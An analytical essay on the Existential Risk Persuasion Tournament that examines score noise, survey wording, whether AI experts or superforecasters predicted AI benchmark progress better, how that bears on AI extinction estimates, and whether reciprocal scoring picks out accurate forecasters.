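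The formula assumes that luck on one question is independent of luck on the next, which clearly wasn't true for the XPT. Several AI benchmarks rose faster than most participants had expected, so anyone who expected fast progress did well on all of them. Four good answers may therefore come from one correct belief. If luck on different questions had an average correlation of only 0.1, averaging over 38 questions would reduce its influence only as much as averaging over about eight independent ones. Scores could then look consistent across questions partly because of shared luck.

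*Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study of another forecasting competition, suggests that past accuracy becomes a better guide to later accuracy as more questions are scored. It compared ways of predicting who would forecast well, using the data available at different times. When there was little information about past performance, people's psychological traits were useful predictors of their later accuracy. Past performance became the stronger predictor only as results accumulated. These predictions were also useful for weighting forecasts that hadn't been used to build the model. An XPT participant with a few dozen scored answers, some of them closely related, may still have too short a record for past performance to be the stronger predictor.

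The narrow range of skill in the tournament makes the problem worse. More than half of the participants were superforecasters, whom FRI had invited because of their earlier accuracy. When everyone in a group is fairly good, skill varies less, so luck accounts for more of the difference between scores. This affects the public's scores less, but their pattern has the other explanation already given.

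### Wording and very small probabilities

The extinction forecasts contain noise too, because people have little practice putting numbers on very unlikely events. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a *New York Times* podcast that she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction. Asked for a number, she said perhaps 15%, five times the median of the XPT's AI experts. Two people with much the same belief may still give probabilities orders of magnitude apart.

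In FRI's survey of the public, median estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of more than half a million after respondents saw the list of known small probabilities. The median for AI extinction fell from 2% to one in 30 million. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to one in 15 million, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris.

AI's median was 40% of the median for all causes before the change and 50% after it, so the proportion hardly moved. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide, but it suggests that people had a fairly stable sense of how AI compared with other dangers, but almost none of how large the risks were.

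It isn't clear which part of the new wording caused the drop, because respondents both saw examples of rare events and answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement argued that using odds might be enough to cause it, because people mostly see percentages for fairly likely events and odds for very unlikely ones, such as winning a lottery. Another thought the rare examples mattered more and proposed testing the two changes separately by showing one group rare events as percentages and another group common events as odds. The first commenter also noted that different wording could divide the superforecasters' estimates by 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, and both groups would still have been less affected than the public.

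A change that lowered everyone's log-odds by the same amount would leave every correlation unchanged, so wording weakens a correlation only when it affects people differently. Some of the public moved to the lowest number offered and others presumably moved less, so the differences between people may well be large. If turning a belief into a number added random variation with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the forecasts' total standard deviation were 1.5 orders of magnitude, their reliability would be 1 − 1/1.5², or about 0.56.

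Noise in two measures shrinks the correlation observed between them to roughly the true correlation times the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.44 for the accuracy scores and 0.56 for the forecasts, that multiplier is about 0.5, so a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would show up as about 0.15. A correlation that small could easily be indistinguishable from zero in FRI's data.

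Luck in the scores makes the shift from reweighting smaller, because some of the extra weight goes to people who were only lucky. Random variation in the forecasts doesn't change the shift on average, because it makes the forecasts more spread out and lowers their correlation with the scores in the same proportion, and these effects cancel in the weighting formula. If the assumed reliability of the scores is right, weights based on perfect knowledge of skill could move the estimate by a factor of up to 2.3, compared with 1.7 for weights based on the existing scores. This would be a reason to collect better scores but not to adjust the present estimate, because the noise is not evidence of whether the better forecasters differ from the others, or in which direction.

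FRI has a way to measure part of the noise in the forecasts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which people estimate small probabilities that researchers already know, such as the chance of death by lightning. In answers from a few hundred people, some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate estimates than others, though Karger warned that this might not hold up with more data. The same method could show how much each person's estimates change when only the wording changes.

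### Early forecasts that hardly differed

More reliable measurements would help only if people with different views on extinction had also made different short-run forecasts, and for the most part they hadn't. In 2024, before the scoring, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he expected "muddled" results, with superforecasters more accurate on some questions and experts on others. He added that the scores might not be very informative anyway, because participants had disagreed so little about the short run. FRI had compared the short-run forecasts of the participants most and least concerned about risk and found them surprisingly similar, with some differences. Karger and colleagues likewise found that those most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future.

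People who give similar forecasts get similar scores, whatever happens. If a worried participant gives an event a 25% chance and an unworried one gives it 20%, their Brier errors are 0.56 and 0.64 if it happens, and 0.06 and 0.04 if it doesn't. Their errors differ by at most 0.08, while the outcome changes each person's error by 0.5 or more. Over a few dozen questions like this, small differences in which questions each person answered could easily affect their scores more than the difference in outlook.

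Such agreement is not surprising if the dispute is about whether change will speed up. Karger compares the problem to telling a flat line from an exponential curve near the beginning. If two quantities start at 100 in 2022, and one grows by 10 a year while the other grows by 10% a year, they reach 120 and 121 in 2024 but 880 and about 169,000 in 2100. Two forecasters who expected different paths would have nearly the same accuracy score in 2024, even though one of them would be wrong by a factor of almost 200 in 2100.

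To the extent that this explains the near-zero correlation, the correction for noise doesn't apply, because more participants or more questions of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate near zero. The result would then not be evidence that worried and unworried participants are equally good judges of AI risk, because the test gave neither side much chance to outscore the other.

Mixing topics may also have hidden a difference in accuracy. A participant who expected all technology to advance quickly would have scored better on the AI benchmarks but worse on hydrogen and carbon capture, which advanced more slowly than the median forecaster in either group predicted. If the people most worried about AI tended to expect fast change everywhere, their better scores on AI and worse scores on climate technology would partly cancel, which could produce an overall correlation near zero.

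## What changes if only the AI questions count?

Superforecasters and experts had almost the same overall accuracy, but that score combines questions about AI with questions about climate technology and weapons. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

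| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio, experts to superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary-school students | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| AI's score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from 57 academic and professional subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| AI's score on QuALITY, reading questions about passages several thousand words long | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
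| Gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | – |

Neither group thought any of these results more likely than not, so the AI experts were less wrong rather than right.

### From four results to a new estimate

An analyst can turn this record into weights by treating each group as a model of the future and giving more weight to the model that assigned a higher probability to what happened. The analyst multiplies the odds that the experts' model is the better one by the likelihood ratio in the last column. The pooled estimate is the average of the two extinction medians, 0.38% and 3%, weighted by the updated odds. The estimates below are an illustration calculated from FRI's figures, not a published result.

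With equal weights, the pooled estimate is 1.7%. If the four results are independent pieces of evidence, their ratios multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. The experts' model then gets 98.5% of the weight, and the estimate rises to about 3.0%.

But the four results are probably not independent, because one correct belief about the pace of AI could explain them all. If they were independent, the superforecasters' four probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000, a figure few of them would have accepted. At the other extreme, the four results may amount to a single observation. The fourth root of 65, about 2.8, is then a reasonable summary of the evidence. Using it puts 74% of the weight on the experts and produces an estimate of 2.3%.

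The result also depends on how much an analyst trusted the AI experts beforehand:

| Weight on AI experts before the results | Estimate before | After, as one observation | After, as four independent observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 25% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

If the results count as one observation, someone who initially puts 10% of the weight on the experts ends with a lower estimate than the starting estimate of someone who uses equal weights.

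This method can never give more than 3%, because that is the higher of the two medians. But on the same evidence, a forecaster who had given each result a 50% chance, which neither group did, would have beaten the AI experts by about 31 to 1 if the results are independent. Such a forecaster might have put the chance of extinction well above 3% or below 0.38%, and the comparison between the groups doesn't show which.

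The choice of questions may also exaggerate the experts' lead. The 38 resolved questions included other indicators of AI progress, but FRI's summary gives both groups' probabilities only for these four. If FRI picked them because the results were surprising, the choice favoured whichever group expected faster progress.

### Experts were too optimistic about climate technology

A forecaster can do well on fast-moving benchmarks by understanding AI or just by expecting technology to advance quickly. The climate questions give some reason to suspect the second explanation. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster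 had expected 320,000 tonnes and the median expert 600,000.

Both groups were too optimistic, and the experts more so. But the experts on these questions were climate specialists, not the AI experts who forecast the benchmarks, so the pattern doesn't show that AI experts expect rapid change everywhere. It fits the idea that specialists expect more from their own technology than generalists do. The specialists' forecasts turned out to be more accurate than the generalists' for AI, but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture.

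If the experts get extra weight because of that general lean, the climate results should reduce that weight. If each of the two climate results favoured the superforecasters by 2 to 1, including them would lower the combined ratio from 65 to about 16 for all six results, and the typical ratio from 2.8 to 1.6. With equal starting weights, the estimate would be 2.8% if the results were independent and 2.0% if they counted as one observation.

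Someone who thinks that AI experts had specific knowledge, perhaps because they followed new benchmark results more closely, could reject this adjustment. The four AI results can't distinguish such knowledge from a general expectation of fast progress, because both predict good scores when progress is fast. Questions on which AI moved slowly would help separate the two. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 111 questions that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019 from the forecasting platform Metaculus, 69 of which had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated measures of computing power, publications and economic activity. A general expectation of fast progress would have improved scores on the benchmark questions and worsened them on the others.

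### Slow forecasts fail first

Timing may also have helped the AI experts. Someone who predicted in 2022 that AI would win Olympiad gold in 2035 was clearly wrong by July 2025. If AI had not won gold until 2040, a forecast of 2028 would not have been clearly wrong until 2029.

The XPT asked participants in which year AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That question could resolve by mid-2025 only because AI succeeded early. Otherwise it would probably still be open, and the superforecasters would have received no credit for predicting slower progress. Questions about a fixed date, such as the best benchmark score at the end of a given year, resolve regardless of how fast AI progresses.

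Suppose, for example, that there are ten unrelated goals for AI. Each goal not yet reached has a 10% chance of being reached each year under a fast model and a 2% chance under a slow one. In the third year, AI reaches one of the ten. The probability of reaching that goal in the third year was 8.1% under the fast model and 1.9% under the slow model, so this result favours the fast model by 4.2 to 1. Each of the nine goals still unmet after three years favours the slow model by 1.3 to 1, and together they favour it by about 10 to 1. All ten goals combined therefore favour the slow model by 2.4 to 1, but an analyst who scored only the goal that was reached would favour the fast model.

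The same asymmetry appears in one of the XPT's questions for 2030, which is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The Forecasting Research Institute reports forecasts of 1% from superforecasters and 9% from domain experts. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. It would take about 26 independent results like that to cancel a single yes. The small advantage from a no is fair because both groups think a no very likely, but it means that evidence against the experts will build up slowly if they are wrong about the pace of AI.

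### Better capability forecasts and the risk of extinction

The likelihood-ratio calculation assumes that a group's success in forecasting AI benchmarks should raise trust in everything else it believes about AI. That is a large assumption, because benchmarks bear mainly on when powerful AI will arrive. To estimate extinction risk, a forecaster also has to judge whether people will lose control of it or misuse it, and whether anyone would survive.

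Disagreement about timing can explain only part of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI is 2060, which leaves 40 years before 2100, and the experts' is 2046, which leaves 54. If the yearly risk is constant once such AI exists, adopting the experts' date would raise the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to only about 0.5%.

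A faster pace could matter more than this, because governments and safety researchers would have less time to prepare. In LEAP, FRI's recurring survey, experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress up to 2030 as with slow progress. If superforecasters' views on extinction responded as strongly, switching from slow to rapid progress would raise their estimate from 0.38% to 1.9%, still below the AI experts' 3%.

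In more recent LEAP results, superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do, but they remain optimistic about its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the eighth wave, from April and May 2026. Superforecasters' median date for AI succeeding 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours was 2028, and experts' was 2030. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, superforecasters expected it in 2047 and experts in 2050. Yet 70% of superforecasters thought AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 58% of experts. This is only indirect evidence about extinction risk, because a positive overall effect is compatible with some risk of extinction.

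### Who has forecast AI well since?

Other forecasting exercises could show whether the XPT's result was a fluke. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran an early one, a series of contests on AI benchmarks, from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and did so again in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports instead that experts underestimated progress more than forecasters did. But the quotation it gives supports only the claim that progress was faster than forecasters expected, so the first account seems more reliable.

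Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of results. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 40% a year earlier and 94% by September 2026.

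Todd's ranking matches the XPT's AI results, but it is an informal comparison by someone who had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. It also covers a period of rapid progress, so anyone who tended to predict fast change would have ranked well.

Experts also made large errors, especially in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Todd reports that AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters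 had that summer put the chance of this happening in 2026 at 5%.

Alexander, who had talked to people at FRI, calls AI an anomaly in forecasting. Specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but both groups have underestimated AI progress every year. Skill at predicting elections or wars seems to carry over poorly to AI, which is a good reason to score AI questions separately.

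### Did worried forecasters do better?

None of these comparisons tests whether individuals who worried more about AI also forecast it better. The closest thing to such a test is a survey by AI Digest, a website about trends in AI. Its 421 respondents made forecasts for the end of 2025 and could skip any question. They answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*.

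Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. Three-quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. Their median forecasts were often close:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (a score of 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
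| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

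Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, almost exactly the 80% expected of well-calibrated people. For revenue, only 58% did.

So a mostly worried group forecast AI benchmarks quite well, but the survey had no comparable group of unworried people, and Epoch AI didn't test whether worry was correlated with accuracy. Epoch AI did compare respondents who expected this very capable AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the benchmark questions, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). People who expected such AI sooner forecast faster benchmark progress, but this gave them no advantage on average.

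Beliefs about timing only roughly indicate how worried people are. Epoch AI notes that people can also agree about benchmarks and disagree about what the scores mean. In its example, Eli Lifland expected AGI around 2031, while Ege Erdil expects it to take decades, largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to replacing human workers.

The survey also included questions more directly related to risk, about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, and it did. Even a worried group had underestimated this change, but one result is weak evidence about who is right on extinction.

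A few very worried people ranked near the top. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the AI Futures Project, lists three of the organisation's staff who finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. The organisation is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman and endangers humanity. These three had agreed to publish their names with their forecasts, so staff who did badly may be missing from the list. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress.

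*AI 2027* overestimated the pace of AI progress but underestimated revenue. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. According to Todd, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

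### FRI's search for the best AI forecasters

Forecasts differ widely within both the expert and superforecaster groups. In LEAP's fourth wave, from late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that it did so by solving just five of 15 problems, but the median expert's forecast was still clearly too low, unlike those of many superforecasters.

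Weighting individuals by their own record on AI would make use of such differences. Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), has been underwhelmed by how well typical experts and superforecasters predict AI capabilities. FRI is trying to identify the best AI forecasters on the LEAP panel and wants to find out what they believe about other topics. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published a list of these forecasters or their estimates of AI risk.

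LEAP is better suited to this than the XPT was. Its members regularly answer new questions about AI, and Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, so some could outscore others. However, they also found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. If few panel members hold such views, the panel's scores will be weak evidence about whether people who do are better forecasters.

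In the panel's ninth wave, FRI also asked about AI catastrophe, so it should be able to compare the same people's accuracy with their views on risk. The answer would still be rough, because the best-scoring fifth of the panel's roughly 277 experts would be about 55 people. If their forecasts were as spread out as the XPT's extinction forecasts, their median would be uncertain by a factor of about three in each direction.

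## How does reciprocal scoring work, and does it pick out accurate forecasters?

An analyst can compute a reciprocal score as soon as everyone has answered, but must wait for outcomes to compute an accuracy score. Weighting forecasters by their reciprocal scores would make sense only if people who predict opinions well also predict events well.

### Anna, Bob and Charlie

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method that the XPT later adapted. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records, splits them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The prize falls in proportion to the square of the prediction's distance from that median. If the median is 10%, a prediction of 14% reduces the prize by four times as much as a prediction of 12%.

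The method resembles a beauty contest game that the economist John Maynard Keynes described in 1936, in which judges win by picking the faces that the other judges will pick. Judges in that game have no reason to report their own taste. Karger and colleagues argue that skilled forecasters will look for the true answer, because each expects the others to do the same.

Their example has three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They answer separately and win a large prize only if all three answers match.

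Three answers of 0 are an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by switching alone, because a different answer would forfeit the prize. So are three answers of 100 million or of 500 million. The organiser doesn't know in advance which answer careful work would produce, so agreement alone is no sign that anyone did the work.

Karger and colleagues rule out the two careless equilibria by assuming that Anna always does the careful work and that the prize is large enough to be worth the effort. Bob and Charlie know that at least one player always does the careful work, though they needn't know who. Everyone also believes that careful work would lead all of them to the same answer. Bob therefore knows that 0 and 100 million will never win, so he does the careful work too, and Charlie reasons the same way. The argument works for any number of players.

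One diligent player is enough here only because everybody loses the prize if there is a single mismatch. If the target is the median of twelve people's answers and everyone but Anna answers 0, the median is 0 whatever she says, and so is the best prediction of it. With a median, most of the group has to be careful. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* warns that if a tournament has many weak forecasters, the strong ones will foresee the weak ones' answer, and everyone will converge on it.

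The belief that careful work leads to a single answer is also hard to defend for AI extinction, since superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT still disagreed after months of discussion.

### What the equilibrium can't correct

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical version in which forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. Each person receives a clue x about the true value T. The clues are right on average, and more effort makes them more precise. The forecaster chooses a forecast f to make the following cost as small as possible on average:

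a(f − T)² + p(f − m)²

Here m is the average of everyone's forecasts, a is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and p is the size of the prize. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

f = [a × (best guess of T) + p × (best guess of m)] / (a + p).

Other people's clues are also centred on the truth, so x is the forecaster's best guess of both T and m, and the forecaster reports x. A larger prize makes a precise clue more valuable, so it also encourages forecasters to work harder to get one.

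But suppose that every clue is too high by the same amount b and nobody knows it. Everyone still reports x, and the forecasts are as close together as before, so the reciprocal scores don't change, but the average forecast is now wrong by b. Reciprocal scoring can reward people for finding out what careful forecasters believe, but it can't detect a mistake they all share.

Suppose one forecaster knows that the others are too high by b. Their best answer is then x + bp/(a + p). If the prize matters nine times as much to them as the truth, they move 90% of the way towards the others' forecast, even though they think it is too high.

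Karger and colleagues respond to this problem by arguing that forecasters with strong records are not an obviously biased target. Superforecasters were well calibrated on many kinds of questions in earlier tournaments, so people have little reason to expect them to err in a particular direction. This argument is weaker for the XPT's experts, because other participants could guess that many of them were worried about AI.

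Private information creates a similar temptation. A forecaster who has read an obscure foreign article may ignore it because they expect the other group hasn't seen it. The authors recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For a team of twelve, it is 28%. Whoever finds the article must also persuade teammates, since one changed forecast hardly moves a median.

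Karger and colleagues suggest discouraging low effort by choosing people who value their reputation among teammates, requiring visible contributions to the discussion, and having outside judges rate written explanations. Two friends on different teams could also agree on their answers in advance. This is harder if team membership is anonymous, if there are several teams, or if each forecast is compared with those of randomly chosen people on other teams. These measures seem sensible, but none of them helps if careful people make the same mistake.

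### Does the incentive work?

Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on questions whose answers they could check. On 4 and 5 June 2021 they recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them to forecast what ten quantities would be on 30 June. Five concerned COVID-19: new cases in New York, new cases and deaths in India, and vaccinations in India and the United States. The others were the oil price, the S&P 500 share index, the highest temperatures in New York and Sydney, and the number of earthquakes worldwide.

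Participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles for each quantity. They could research each question for up to five minutes. The researchers used rules fixed in advance to exclude 195 people who had failed attention checks, finished too quickly or given impossible answers, which left 1,284.

Everyone received $5, and the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. In the first, the five most accurate forecasters would each win $100. In the reciprocal condition, the same prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control condition, five people chosen by lottery would each win $100. Seventeen superforecasters also took the survey and could win prizes for accuracy.

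The table shows the median participant's error, in standard deviations of the control group's errors. Lower numbers mean smaller errors. The control group's mean is zero, but its median is below zero because a few of its members made very large errors.

| Condition | People | Error of the 50th percentile | Error of all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
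| Prize for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, the error of the 50th percentile, reciprocal scoring did as well as paying for accuracy (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. When the researchers scored all five percentiles, the reciprocal group was slightly but significantly worse than the accuracy group (p = 0.03). Its improvement over the control group was about two-thirds as large as the accuracy group's.

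The result on the main measure doesn't prove that the two incentives are equally good. The two groups' average errors differed by 0.06, with a margin of error of about 0.13, while paying for accuracy reduced the average error by 0.18 compared with the control group. Reciprocal scoring could therefore have produced anything from almost none of that improvement to all of it, though the low end is unlikely because the reciprocal scoring group differed significantly from the control group.

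The participants also had an easier strategic problem than Bob and Charlie. Their instructions explained that superforecasters are very accurate and that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The experiment is good evidence that this incentive makes people put in effort when they trust the target panel, but it provides much less evidence about what they do when they doubt the panel's accuracy.

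### Agreement about COVID-19

In the second study, Karger and colleagues used the method to estimate how many American lives various policies would save, which can't be checked. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated COVID-19 deaths with no change in policy, under eleven policies, and under two bundles of them. They worked for two weeks and won more the closer they came to the other team's medians.

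The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths averted in 2020. They expected the most from a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, and the least from a $20 billion vaccine prize. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning only large gatherings, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders. Astral Codex Ten notes that teams could also agree because they had all copied the results of the same leading paper.

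The teams agreed about policies, but they shared a large error in their forecasts of total deaths, which are a better check on accuracy. Their median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, but the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, with a 95th percentile of 300,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by late September.

After the tournament, 19 participants completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven had sometimes given answers that differed from their beliefs, by 15% on average. Four participants said they had expected the other team to be biased, and three thought they had information it lacked, so two of the predicted problems occurred, though on a small scale.

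### An incentive is not a test of skill

Both studies concern the quality of forecasts when reciprocal scores determine people's pay. Weighting depends on a different claim, that people with better reciprocal scores are more accurate forecasters. Paying people by reciprocal score could make everyone work harder even if the scores ranked them badly.

Reciprocal scoring can rank the less accurate of two forecasters higher. Suppose the true value is 40 and the panel's median is 20. Dana forecasts 22 and Eli forecasts 38. Dana gets the better reciprocal score, because Dana's squared distance from the panel's median is 4 and Eli's is 324. But Eli's forecast is more accurate, with a squared distance from the true value of 4, compared with 324 for Dana's.

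More generally, let e be a person's error and b the panel's error on the same question. The squared distance from the panel is

(e − b)² = e² − 2eb + b².

The term b² is the same for everyone who answers the question, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The term e² is the person's true squared error, which is what an analyst wants to measure. The middle term improves the scores of people who make the same mistakes as the panel and worsens the scores of people who avoid them. A panel with small errors will therefore rank people well, but one with large shared errors may rank less accurate people above more accurate ones.

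The 2021 paper's correlations don't test whether individuals with better reciprocal scores are more accurate. The 0.83 correlation is between two teams' rankings of policies. In the first study, the researchers could have checked whether people whose forecasts were closer to the superforecasters' were also closer to the outcomes, but the paper doesn't report that correlation.

### Evidence from people who stay close to the crowd

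The best available evidence is for a related measure, the proxy score, which is the squared distance between a person's forecast and the crowd's combined forecast. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) compared it with other ways to identify good forecasters among 515 participants in the Good Judgment Project, the geopolitical tournament that produced the original superforecasters.

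The researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves and checked whether a measure from one half predicted errors on the other. Measures of personal traits came from separate tests. A positive correlation means people who score higher on the measure tend to make larger errors.

| Measure | Correlation with errors on other questions |
|---|---|
| Past forecasting errors | 0.74 |
| Distance from the crowd, all forecasts | 0.60 |
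| Distance from the crowd, first forecasts only | 0.52 |
| Average size of changes to a forecast | 0.45 |
| Frequency of changes | −0.32 |
| Score on reasoning tests | −0.27 |
| Political knowledge | −0.10 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Among measures that don't need outcomes, distance from the crowd was clearly the best for identifying accurate forecasters. If the scores follow a normal curve, the 20% of forecasters closest to the crowd would do about 0.84 standard deviations better than average on new questions, compared with about 1.04 for the 20% with the best past accuracy.

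Reciprocal scoring works so well partly because it avoids some of the luck in accuracy scores. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* explains that uncertainty about an outcome adds error to any estimate of skill that relies on that outcome. For example, someone who correctly gives an event a 30% chance has a Brier error of 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, but is 2 percentage points from a crowd forecast of 32% either way.

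Other studies found weaker relationships. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe one in which 175 people forecast eleven events, and proxy scores correlated at 0.44 with errors on other questions. In another, when two people were compared, the one with the better proxy score on 30 questions was more accurate on new questions about 65% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.45. The study of eleven events also found that proxy scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than strong ones. They are therefore more useful for removing the worst participants than for choosing a top quintile, especially in a tournament where most people are already good.

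These correlations don't apply directly to reciprocal scores. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe reciprocal scoring but don't test it, because it requires an extra prediction that the Good Judgment Project hadn't collected. A proxy score measures how close a person's own forecast of the event is to the crowd's, so if the crowd is usually nearly right, people close to it are too. A reciprocal score measures how well a person predicts the crowd's view, which they can do perfectly while holding a much less accurate view themselves.

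For proxy scores to pick out accurate forecasters, the crowd also has to be accurate. In the XPT, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by July 2025, and it did win. A participant who said 2% would have had a very good proxy score and one who said 50% a very bad one, although 50% was closer to the truth. Proxy scores would therefore have favoured less accurate forecasters on the questions where AI surprised nearly everyone.

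### How the XPT's version differed

In the 2021 experiment, people gave one forecast as both their own estimate and their prediction of the panel's. On the XPT's long-run questions, participants gave their own beliefs separately from their predictions of both groups' beliefs, and FRI scored only the predictions.

Forecasters who report their own beliefs separately from their predictions of the experts' answers aren't tempted to misreport those beliefs. Someone who thinks the experts are too worried can predict a high number for them and still give a low number as their own. The XPT's headline medians therefore reflect forecasters' beliefs better than medians from the 2021 method would have.

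But the equilibrium argument no longer gives participants a reason to find the truth. To earn the prize, they need to predict what two groups believe, and FRI had not chosen the experts for their forecasting accuracy. A participant who predicted 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts would have matched both final medians exactly, but that would not show which median is closer to the truth.

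Participants could score well for several reasons. Some may have understood both sides' arguments, which could plausibly improve their own judgement. Others may have read their teammates' numbers carefully or known people in the relevant field. By the fourth stage, teams could see one another's forecasts, so anyone who updated a prediction at that stage had less need to guess what others believed.

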